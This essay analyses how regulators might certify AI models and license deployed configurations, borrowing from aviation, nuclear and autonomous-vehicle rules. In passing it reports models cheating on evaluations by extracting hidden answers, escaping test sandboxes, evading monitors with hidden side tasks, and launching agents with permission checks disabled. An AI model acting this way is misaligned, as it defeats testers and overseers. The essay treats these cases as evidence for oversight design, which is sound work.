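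The second measurement went wrong in another way, because the model cheated. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts.

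| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement, though each has some merit. The usual method gives no credit for tasks that the model cheated on but might have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success confuses programming skill with skill at breaking tests. But a regulator worried about hacking would want to know about the second skill, and a model that extracts hidden code from a test environment has demonstrated some of it.

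METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Neither suggested that Sol was far ahead of other models. That was a reasonable judgment in June, but it would be a seriously flawed basis for a certificate, because evaluators can't use the trend to identify a model that departs from it.

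### Arguments from inability

Developers do already argue that some of their models are too weak to be dangerous. Such an argument can form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Clymer and colleagues named this type of argument in 2024. Later that year, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked one out in detail for cyberattacks. An inability argument claims that the system could not do the harmful thing even with all its safeguards removed. Theirs proceeds as follows:

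1. The developer lists the easiest ways in which the model could cause serious harm. One example is a person with no technical training who uses it to attack critical national infrastructure with the skill of a junior security specialist.
2. It chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as finding and exploiting planted flaws. It sets a pass mark by measuring how people of different skill levels do on the same tasks.
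3. It tests the model in several set-ups, including unaided agents and people working with the model.
4. It shows that the model stayed below the mark, and that the testers tried hard enough to elicit its abilities.

The last step matters most. Goemans and colleagues say modest elicitation may be enough for an unskilled attacker, but for a sophisticated one, testers should add tools and scaffolds, train the model further, and ideally continue until no known method promises a large improvement. They note that the argument could still fail, because some people who discover better methods will keep them secret, and because a government may hold private data on software flaws that would make further training more effective than anything the testers could do. They therefore recommend setting the pass mark conservatively, so that a modest improvement on what the testers achieved would not make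 the model dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart think no amount of effort to draw out a model's capabilities can establish an upper bound on them. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the best a model can do, and a new scaffold, more training or a long set of worked examples in the input might let the model do more. Models may also underperform on tests, by accident or on purpose.

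Barnett and Thiergart concede that inability arguments could in principle work against misuse. A human attacker can use only the abilities he manages to elicit, so if the evaluators are better at elicitation than any likely attacker, their failure is good evidence that he would fail too. The evaluators can have advantages such as a version of the model without safeguards and permission to train it for attacks. But if the weights are public or stolen, an attacker can have these advantages too, and a government may have more expertise than the evaluators from the beginning. Barnett and Thiergart make no such concession for an AI system that pursues its own aims, since it might use abilities that no human had found.

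This concession narrows the disagreement considerably. Goemans and colleagues do not promise a bound on everything M could do, and they acknowledge that some of their claims could turn out false. The remaining dispute is over whether evaluators can know that they have outdone the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart judged that the evaluations of 2024 did not outdo them.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who specialise in conventional safety engineering, raise a different objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say AI safety cases infer safety from a developer's failure to find problems in a finished system, whereas aircraft makers reduce the chance of harm through engineering decisions throughout development, with testing as one step among many. They suggest that AI developers could likewise change how they train a model to limit its knowledge of, say, chemical and biological weapons.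 That would strengthen a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability by giving a reason why. Limiting M's ability to break into software this way would be harder, because the skills involved are close to those it uses to repair software.

### Why a wing test is easier to rely on

US airworthiness rules define an aircraft's limit load as the greatest load expected in service. The structure must carry 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing. A manufacturer can show this by pulling a full-size wing upward with jacks until it bears the required load.

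Strictly, this test also yields only a lower bound. It shows that the wing can carry *at least* 1.5 times its limit load, and the wing may be much stronger. A lower bound is enough for the wing because extra strength doesn't endanger passengers, but it isn't enough for M, because the danger is that M is more capable than anyone knows.

The factor of 1.5 also depends on established engineering. Load is a quantity with units, a wing that survives one load will normally survive a smaller one of the same kind, and engineers know which combinations of gusts and manoeuvres strain it most. Testers of M have no comparable theory for identifying the worst-case scaffold. Having proper units would not be enough to make the factor work. METR's time horizon is measured in hours, but its second estimate for Sol is about six times its first because of a disagreement about scoring, a difference far larger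 than a margin of 1.5 would cover. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving AI models the way the FAA approves aircraft, lists designing reliable experiments for each requirement among the major challenges.

### A ceiling with stated effort, a margin and an expiry date

The best reply is to certify less. A regulator could drop the claim that M cannot do something whoever tries, and certify that people with stated skills and resources tried and failed, with room to spare, and that the finding holds for a limited time. For M, the terms might look like this, with illustrative figures:

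- **Effort.** Ten security specialists worked on M for eight weeks, with its safeguards off and permission to train it further.
- **Tests.** M had up to 100 million tokens per trial and never succeeded in 300 independent trials against networks with ordinary defences.
- **Finding.** Operators may treat M as unable to break into well-defended networks, in scaffolds of the kinds tested, if they allow it no more than ten million tokens per task.
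- **Expiry.** The finding lapses after twelve months.

The 300 trials indicate that M's success rate against ordinary networks is below about 1 per cent in the tested set-up. The margin comes from using easier targets and ten times the tokens that the certificate allows. McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend that test reports give performance as a function of computing effort. They note that results at each budget bear on what attackers with that level of funding could do.

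An expiry date makes sense because M's surroundings change even if M does not. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) observed that a model might one day use later models as tools. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that developers cannot test constantly, so the margin has to cover whatever people learn between tests. If someone gets M to exceed the ceiling before the expiry date, the regulator will need a way to revise the ceiling.

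Parts of such a certificate already exist. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it gave the model's time horizon as a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor, with no risk-critical changes in its design, training incentives or what it could access. A regulator could turn a statement like that into a certificate by adding a date and making the conditions binding.

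The weak point is the size of the margin. The Naptime scaffold raised a success rate from 5 to 71 per cent, and Astra gained 37 points from a change of harness. A margin of ten or twenty points would have been too small for either. These are among the largest jumps on record, and both started from scaffolds that suited the model poorly, so a serious elicitation effort would leave less to find, though nobody can yet say how much less. Barnett and Thiergart make a related objection to the safety buffers in developers' own policies, which rely on a model showing milder warning signs before it becomes dangerous. They see no good reason to expect the signs to come first. M's failures against ordinary networks would be reassuring only if it had no other way to become capable of defeating well-defended ones.

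Such a certificate would be most credible for a model that its developer hosts on its own computers and that faces attackers with modest resources. It would be much weaker for a model with public weights. It would also help less with C, the unattended coding agent, than with B, because no person has to approve C's actions and an ability the testers missed could appear in ordinary use. It would apply to either agent only while the scaffold stayed within the kinds tested. Giving C a new type of memory, or letting it call a second model, could take it outside the certificate, and the regulator would then have to test M again.

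## Licensing each deployed configuration of a model

After certifying model M, a regulator still has to decide what M may do in a particular business with particular tools. Licensing each use separately makes sense only if risk depends on the configuration, which is the second premise.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing how and where it will be used. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may mention only an urgent deadline, while the harm is in the linked web page, which the model isn't given, so a model would have to refuse to write any emails to guarantee that it refused every phishing email.

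Narayanan and Kapoor think the same problem arises with biological weapons, since most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary bioengineering. A propagandist could likewise ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also think misuse is easier to detect afterwards, from the hundreds of queries an account may have made, than from each request as it arrives.

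This is a good argument for reviewing configurations, because M's certificate would cover none of these defences, but the certificate would still be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any setting. They also want outside testers to build strong attacks with new models, to give early warning of what criminals could soon do. Those tests would produce much of the evidence needed to certify M.

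Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures should apply to the model and others to the system or its use. His reply is most convincing for abilities that are dangerous in almost any setting. If M could guide an untrained person through making a chemical weapon, it would be dangerous even in a plain chat window.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that chatbots added much to this danger, because the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a model released that September judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is the developer's own judgment, but it weakens the weapons example. The phishing example still holds, because even a more capable model lacks any information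 the user withholds.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic released that model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1 directly. The two have identical weights but different safeguards. In Fable, a detector monitors the model's internal activity. If an exchange looks related to hacking, the detector passes it to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. If it is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

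In Anthropic's hacking tests, Fable performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 because the filter triggered consistently in all of them. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts on part of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed. The safeguards make much less difference in ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores of 55.8 per cent for Fable and 60.9 per cent for Mythos on one coding test.

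The pair is strong evidence for the second premise, since changing only the safeguards greatly changed what a user could do. But that difference depends on the safeguards working. Anthropic says getting past them is extremely difficult but not impossible, and anyone who did so would have access to Mythos's abilities.

Anthropic also sells a third configuration of the same weights, Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any business with an enterprise subscription can use it, even one that Anthropic has not vetted for Mythos. Anthropic therefore controls a powerful ability partly by choosing who may use it and partly by limiting the task it performs.

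Anthropic assesses the risk of hacking by testing the model without safeguards, then decides what each release needs. This is close to a two-stage approval, except that the developer grants both approvals to itself. A regulator would also need access to the model without safeguards, because testers who could reach only the public version might badly underestimate the model's abilities. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, the previous public version answered 93 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, or 56 per cent if refusals counted as failures.

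The model also matters when the set-up stays the same. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested several models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks could not be completed without escaping it. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The last figure needs some caution because Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart were more likely than other recent Claude models to say they suspected a test. Still, an operator who left a gap in C's network filter would probably run a much larger risk with Mythos 5 than with Mythos 5.2.

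### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would be one way to approve a configuration. Each certificate would cap an agent's autonomy at one of the five levels they define.

| Level | User's role | What the user must be able to do | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the work, and call on the agent or approve its actions | Microsoft Copilot |
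| 2 | Collaborator | Take over the work at any point, or hand it back | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Give the agent detailed feedback and preferences | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Approve consequential actions, and choose which ones need approval | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5 | Observer | Switch the agent off | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case except that the developer argues that the agent operates at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute, a non-profit such as METR or a company. It would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

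Feng and colleagues also suggest a test, called an assisted evaluation, to find the right level. The evaluator sets a pass mark and has a person, or another AI system, stand by to help:

1. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the helper may approve or reject its actions. An agent that now passes is at level 4.
3. If it still falls short, the helper also gives advice, as a consultant would, and becomes more involved in each later round until the agent passes.

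Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent, and M's coding agent scores 82 per cent alone, 86 per cent with approvals and 93 per cent with advice. The agent would be at level 3. Five rounds of testing could be expensive, so the evaluator may start at the level it expects and work from there.

The test measures the least human help an agent needs to finish its work, which is less useful to a regulator than to a buyer. An agent that scored 95 per cent alone would reach level 5 even if it deleted a database in some of its failures. For B, the supervised coding agent, the regulator needs to know how often the approver stops a harmful change. Feng and colleagues recognise part of this problem, asking how an agent can reliably tell which actions need approval and how to stop a badly behaved agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky ones.

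Their certificate covers the model, prompts, tools and environment in a single approval. It resembles the older nuclear route, Part 50, under which the regulator reviewed each plant as a whole. A second company that put M into a different scaffold would have to start the approval process again. The advantage is that the tests apply to the agent people will use, and nobody has to establish a ceiling for M in configurations that do not exist yet. If the first premise fails, a regulator could still issue certificates of this kind, but it would have to do many more full reviews.

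### ExxonMobil's two ratings

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that does make two separate decisions. Reviewers first rate what a system is able to do, from C1 to C5, and then decide how much it may do, from A1 to A5. (These letters have nothing to do with configurations A and C of model M.)

| Level | Capability (C) | Permitted autonomy (A) |
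|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns results when called | Does a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Recommends, while people do everything else |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that people define | Acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or another way to limit harm |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Works towards a goal within fixed constraints, with no approval of individual steps |
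| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts as it goes | Makes and carries out decisions under policies set in advance |

A system's C rating limits its A rating, so a C4 system can have at most A4. Reviewers then use the company's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower A rating if it is not. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the system.

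The ExxonMobil employees who wrote the scheme report on two systems in use. The first repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When asked, it finds the gaps, reads the logs to work out the cause and starts a repair job. Reviewers rated it C4 but allowed it only A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the result or introduce errors that nobody notices. A person therefore approves the consequential actions. The reviewers let it act at all because staff can check its results against the true data and undo its repairs. Being able to undo repairs is a weaker safeguard against unnoticed errors, because staff have to find an error before they can undo it.

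The second system advises engineers, who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It searches records, reads equipment drawings and calculates equipment sizes. Reviewers rated it C3 but limited it to A2, which means it can only advise. Engineers often have no independent answer to check its conclusions against, and they need judgment to interpret them. A company also cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

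In both cases reviewers set the permission one level below the maximum, for reasons specific to the work. This supports the second premise, but only as a record of one company's decisions, and nobody outside the company had to agree with the ratings. Zheng and colleagues give no data on errors or incidents before or after the decisions and leave evaluation of the scheme to future work.

The capability rating also differs from a certificate for a model. It applies to the whole system, because connecting several agents can produce abilities that none of them has alone. Each part of the data-repair system would rate only C3. The scale describes how independently a system can work, not whether it could, for example, break into a network. A regulator could still separate the two decisions in the same way. ExxonMobil can move the data-repair system from A3 to A2 and back without rating its capability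 again, and a regulator could likewise change B's licence without testing M again.

### A licence decision for A, B and C

Suppose M has the twelve-month certificate described earlier, which also requires human approval for its work unless its network access is limited to listed addresses. A company applies for licences for A, B and C.

**Configuration A**, the chat assistant, cannot change anything outside the conversation, so the regulator can concentrate on misuse. The company would have to show that the assistant has no hidden tools and that someone checks each account for patterns of misuse. If testing had shown that M could help people make weapons, A would also need a filter like Fable's, and the company would have to provide evidence that skilled attackers had tried to get past it. Without such a finding, the regulator could grant the licence on little more than a description and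 a test of the monitoring.

**Configuration B** depends on its reviewers. The number of harmful changes that reach the main version of the code in a year is roughly

N × h × m,

where N is the number of tasks, h is the share in which M proposes a harmful change, and m is the share of those changes that get past review. Suppose B does 20,000 tasks a year and M proposes a harmful change in one task out of 1,000. That makes 20 harmful changes. If reviewers miss 10 per cent of them, two get through.

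The company can measure m by planting harmful changes among the ordinary ones and having developers review them at their normal pace. If the developers catch 54 of 60, the estimate of m is 10 per cent, though with so few trials the true figure could be about 20 per cent. The company would also have to show that nobody can merge a change without approval. The regulator could license B if it could accept two to four harmful changes a year in this repository, but it probably could not accept that many in software that controls medical equipment.

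Configuration C has no reviewer. If automatic tests missed half of the harmful changes, ten a year would get through instead of two. A version of M that proposed half as many harmful changes would halve both numbers, so the regulator needs to know about the model as well as the configuration.

The formula is too optimistic if a model hides what it is doing, because m then rises with the model's skill. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 could complete a hidden side task without an automatic monitor noticing. The model succeeded in about 14 per cent of attempts when it could reason at length first and in 22 per cent when it could not. Anthropic found no sign that the model did this of its own accord. But C relies on an automatic monitor, so its operator would have to test that monitor against M rather than reuse a figure from an older model.

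Open network access rules out C as first described, but the narrower version could qualify with the following evidence:

- **A record from B.** The company first runs the agent as B in the same repository for six months. The changes that reviewers reject give a local estimate of h, much as an airline builds up experience at one diversion limit before it gets the next.
- **Tests of the barriers.** Outside testers try to get past the network filter and to make the agent start a second agent with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 starting agents with permission checks disabled, among other workarounds, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. At 5,000 outputs a night, that rate would still allow up to about 180 such events a year.
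- **Recovery.** Staff show that they can restore both the code and any data it has changed.

The last item matters because it is easy to overestimate how much an operator can undo. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes as reversible because the repository keeps the earlier versions. But if C merges a faulty change at one in the morning and it deletes customer records at two, restoring the old code will not bring back the records. The regulator could easily reduce this risk by letting C merge changes overnight but requiring a person to release them to customers in the morning. The regulator could reasonably license C on that condition, for one repository and only until M's certificate expires.

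## Who counts as the operator of an AI system

A licence for C, the unattended coding agent, has to be issued to somebody. The third premise is that an identifiable operator controls the configuration, but several firms may share control of C. Aviation has long had the same difficulty, because one company can own an airliner while another crews it and a third sells the tickets.

### Who operates a leased aircraft

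Under US rules, anyone who uses an aircraft, causes its use or authorises its use "operates" it, so an owner, an airline and a charter customer could all be operating the same flight. To find the party responsible for safety, the FAA asks who has operational control, which means "authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". The FAA's guidance for people who hire aircraft, *Truth in Leasing* (2016), applies this test to two kinds of lease. In a wet lease, the owner supplies the aircraft with at least one crew member and normally remains the operator. In a dry lease, the owner supplies only the aircraft, and the customer normally becomes the operator.

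If an airline hires a 777 and its pilots from another airline, the second airline is normally the operator, even though passengers book with the first. If the first airline hires only the aircraft and uses its own pilots, it becomes the operator.

To decide who operates a leased aircraft, the FAA looks at what the parties do as well as the terms of the lease. It asks who employs the pilots, who decides to start or cancel a flight, who arranges the maintenance, and who sets the fuel and weather requirements. Some owners call a lease "dry" to avoid the rules for charter companies, but fly and service the aircraft themselves. If the owner supplies the pilots, fuel and maintenance, the FAA regards the owner as the operator.

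A private lease of an aircraft over 12,500 pounds must also end with a large-print clause in which one party signs to accept responsibility for operational control. The parties must send the FAA a copy of the lease within 24 hours and carry another in the aircraft. The FAA requires this because some customers had not realised that they were legally responsible for the aircraft they hired.

Intermediaries make the test harder to apply. NATA (2018), a trade association for aviation businesses, points out that someone must have operational control, and that this may be a management company rather than the owner or the customer. In 2011 someone asked the FAA how the test applied when a manager hired the pilots, scheduled the flights and maintained an aircraft that its owner also leased to others. According to Shackelford's *FAA Issues Inconclusive Operational Control Legal Interpretation*, a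 law firm's note, the agency did not really answer the question.

A charter company can also lose control of flights made under its own certificate. In February 2005 a business jet failed to take off at Teterboro, New Jersey, crossed a road and hit a warehouse. Darby Aviation held the certificate, but Platinum Jet Management, which had none, supplied the aircraft and pilots. The NTSB found that the pilots had not checked that the aircraft's load was within balance limits, and it listed Darby's failure to keep operational control as a contributing cause. US rules already barred an air carrier from wet-leasing an aircraft (leasing it with crew) from anyone who lacked separate authority to carry the public. That October, the FAA's *Wet Lease Policy Guidance* (2005) proposed clearer limits on such arrangements.

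The operator of a nuclear plant is easier to identify because the licence names it. Vogtle's licences list several owners, but only Southern Nuclear may operate the reactors. The Atomic Energy Act forbids transferring a licence without the NRC's written consent, even indirectly through the sale of the company that holds it. An AI regulator could easily adopt this rule, so that a licence to operate an AI system would not pass to a new owner that had never shown it could run the system safely.

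### Britain's split between driving and oversight

The closest regimes for autonomous machines cover self-driving cars. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally, in stated places and conditions, with nobody monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. The company must have a good reputation, be financially sound and be competent to do the job, and a public register lists it.

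Some vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a journey, such as the motorway section, and need a person in the driving seat. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the user-in-charge. Under the part headed *Criminal Liability for Vehicle Use*, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The Act's explanatory notes say the user must still insure the car, see that children wear seat belts, and stay awake and ready to take over if the car signals them to.

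A vehicle that needs nobody in charge must have a licensed operator as well as a self-driving entity. The operator keeps track of the vehicle, maintains it and deals with breakdowns, and the notes compare this role to running a bus company. The self-driving entity is responsible if a driverless taxi runs a red light, while the operator is responsible if the taxi has a bald tyre or strands a passenger. One company may hold both roles.

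This is a good answer to the problem of several firms sharing one machine, but nobody has tested it yet. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. In October 2026 the technology trade body techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the statement was still in draft, and expected consultation on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) forecasts wider deployment from 2027.

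An interim permit has allowed driverless passenger trials since 15 May 2026. According to Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance*, a company needs this permit, approval for the vehicle, and the vehicle's listing under an earlier law as capable of driving itself. Local taxi authorities must also consent to a taxi-like service. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that by early September no company had completed the first stage of the permit process in London. Uber and the British firm Wayve instead began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September under ordinary minicab rules. A licensed driver sits in each car and remains legally responsible, even while the software is driving.

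### California's two permits

California divides permission for robotaxis between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a company may run driverless cars on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. A robotaxi company needs both permits, and the CPUC permit depends on the DMV permit.

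In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The CPUC then suspended Cruise's driverless passenger service, because that service required a DMV permit for driverless cars. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, because a separate DMV permit covered that testing.

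The dependence is one-way, so a company that lost only its CPUC permit could still run its cars without passengers. An AI regulator could link its approvals the same way. Suspending M's certificate would then suspend B's and C's licences, but suspending C's licence would not affect M or B.

Cruise also controlled much of the evidence. The DMV said the company had not at first shown it the video of the car dragging the woman, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle a CPUC case accusing it of withholding information. A regulator that relies on an operator to learn what a machine does must therefore be able to get the operator's records. The British Act makes it a crime for regulated companies to withhold or falsify certain safety information.

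California's permits remain in use, and the DMV can also restrict a service without shutting it down. In November 2026 it barred Waymo, a sister company of Google, from the state's motorways after several incidents, including one where three cars drove into a construction zone. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* adds that Waymo suspended its motorway rides elsewhere in the United States.

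State law defines the operator of a driverless car as whoever causes its autonomous technology to engage. Applied to an AI agent, that definition would often make the operator an employee who typed a task and pressed a button, though the employee may have had no say in what the agent could access.

### Lessons from the British Act for AI agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the European think tank interface, applies the British approach to AI agents. Its main principle is that liability should follow control. As an agent becomes more autonomous and its user less able to direct it, responsibility should move towards the companies that built it.

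The brief defines five levels of autonomy, based on the range of an agent's work, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools it can access. At the lowest levels the user is mostly responsible, and at the highest the developers bear more of the liability. The boundary is uncertain because in the brief's summary responsibility begins to shift at level 3, while in the main text users of level 3 agents are still in charge.

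Soder and colleagues also borrow two practical features of British law. Under compulsory insurance, the insurer pays an injured person promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. Handover rules make clear when control returns to the user. An AI agent could similarly ask the user for a decision, and the user would be responsible for it if they had enough time and information to decide.

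They don't want the principle applied mechanically, because a business could then choose the most autonomous agent, supervise it carelessly and argue that the business had no control over it. They would hold users to a duty of care in choosing and overseeing an agent. This duty matters more for AI than for cars, since no authority has approved the agent in advance. They also acknowledge that driving is a more limited activity than an agent's work, and that there was not yet evidence of the Act's effects.

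Liability is also easier to share than a licence. Soder and colleagues treat the model's developer and the scaffold's author as one group, and would often hold the whole group jointly responsible so that a victim need not work out who did what. A court can divide the damages after an accident, but a licensing authority has to decide beforehand who must keep C within its limits. If three firms are jointly responsible, each may expect another to watch it.

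### Six candidates and three tests

The FAA's definition of operational control suggests asking who sets an AI agent's permissions, who can stop it, and who can see what it is doing. The table applies these questions to a typical arrangement for C, in which a business rents the agent from a software firm that calls M over the internet.

| Candidate | Sets permissions | Can stop the agent | Sees its actions |
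|---|---|---|---|
| M's developer | Only M's built-in restrictions and terms of use | Yes, by refusing to run M | Text going into and out of M, but not every effect |
| Cloud host | Only limits on the computers and network | Yes, by shutting down the computer | Mostly traffic and computing load |
| Application builder | The available tools and default settings | Yes, while it runs the scaffold | Usually the full log |
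| Deploying business | Access to its own files, passwords and accounts, and often the approval rules | Yes, by cancelling the run or withdrawing access | The log it receives, and changes to its own systems |
| End user | The task, and sometimes single approvals | Usually only the current task | What appears on the screen |
| Another agent that calls C | Only what its request allows | Perhaps, by cancelling the request | The reply |

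The cloud host can stop C, much as an airport can close its runway, but has little influence over what C does. The calling agent cannot be the operator, whatever it controls, because a regulator cannot fine it or hold it to a promise. For systems with the highest permitted autonomy, Zheng and colleagues similarly place accountability with the organisation that delegates its authority.

That leaves the developer, the application builder and the business as the main candidates. The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes the provider of a system from its deployer. The permissions test is probably the most useful of the three tests. Under it, the operator should be the party whose decision turned B into C, by opening the network connection and removing the approval step. The licence should then require that party to be able to stop the agent and see its actions. If it can do neither, the regulator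 should refuse the licence until the party's contracts give it both powers.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a business, such as an accounting firm, rents an AI agent that runs on a vendor's computers. If the vendor decides which tools the agent has and which actions need approval, and the firm only describes the work, the arrangement resembles a wet lease. The vendor should hold the licence, just as a charter company remains the operator when its customer chooses the destination and the day.

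The answer changes if the firm's administrator connects the agent to the payroll system, turns off approvals and sets it to run overnight. The firm has then made the decisive choices and become the operator, though it may not have realised this. In either case, the vendor will probably name the customer as the responsible party in its terms of service. Soder and colleagues warn that companies using AI often carry too much of the legal burden because they have little power to negotiate. A regulator could copy the FAA by giving more weight to the parties' conduct than to the contract, and by requiring a signed clause that names the operator. The vendor would remain the operator unless a business with the necessary controls signed that clause.

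If M's weights are public, a hobbyist can download them, write a scaffold and run C on a computer at home. He passes all three tests, so he is clearly the operator, but a regulator may have trouble finding him. Aviation regulators are less strict about private flying, and someone who leases an aircraft without a crew for personal use often needs no operating certificate. But the aircraft has a registration number and takes off where people can see it. The hobbyist's agent may go unnoticed until it causes harm, and M's developer cannot stop it. The third premise therefore holds in theory here but is of little practical use to a regulator.

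A retailer tells its AI purchasing agent to get a late shipment moving and to spend no more than $500. The agent asks a freight company's agent to find another route but does not pass on the spending limit. The freight agent asks a payment company's agent to pay a $5,000 fee, and the payment goes through. Each firm controls its own agent and can see its own log, but none can see the whole chain. The retailer can cancel its request but not the payment.

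One solution is to treat each firm as the operator of its own agent. This works for faults inside one agent, but here each agent may have followed its own rules. The chain would also need an operator, and the retailer is the natural choice because it started the task. Its licence could then require three things:

- It may call only agents whose operators hold licences, much as an airline may wet-lease only from a company with its own authority to carry the public.
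- Its spending limit must accompany every request, and any agent that cannot apply the limit must refuse the work.
- A stop command must reach every agent in the chain.

Meeting these conditions would require competing firms to share technical standards, and a stop command cannot recover money already sent. At Teterboro, the certificate holder lost control with only two companies involved. Agents can form longer chains in seconds and choose different partners each time, so a regulator cannot rely on examining each contract. Until shared standards exist, the third premise may be false for open-ended chains.

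**A developer using its own model internally.** M's developer runs C on its own code, with its own scaffold and computers. The developer passes every test for an operator and has a known address, but nobody outside the firm has a reason to check what it does. A rule that applied only when a company sold or released M would miss this use. Aviation rules do not exempt a manufacturer's own use. A company that test-flies its own new design normally needs an experimental certificate from the FAA.

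An identified operator may also lack control of its system. OpenAI was plainly the operator of the agents that probably attacked Hugging Face, but it failed to contain them. A licence for internal use should therefore require that someone outside the development team watches the logs and has the power to stop the run.

### Whether an AI is more like the pilot

All this treats M as part of the machine, but M might instead resemble the pilot, since it interprets instructions and decides what to do in situations its designers did not foresee. If so, licensing people could be a better model for approving it. Lohn (2020) considers this in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, in discussing whether AI is software or an operator, by which he means a person who runs equipment. Pilots and reactor staff qualify through exams and hours of supervised work, and regulators keep checking that they remain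 fit for duty.

This has some advantages for an agent like C. An examiner could measure what it can do and watch how it handles an ambiguous order or a failed tool. It could then work under supervision as B before anyone let it work alone. M's licence might also cover only one kind of scaffold and one kind of work, much as an individual's licence to operate a reactor covers a particular plant and ends if the person leaves the company.

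Lohn thought this was a promising line of research but not a near-term solution, because the exams assume a human candidate. A person who passes a driving test can normally be trusted to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume, even though the test never includes one. A model that does very well in an exam may still fail at something most people would find easy. Lohn was writing mainly about image classifiers. Today's agents can do much more of a whole job, but their abilities are uneven enough that his caution still applies.

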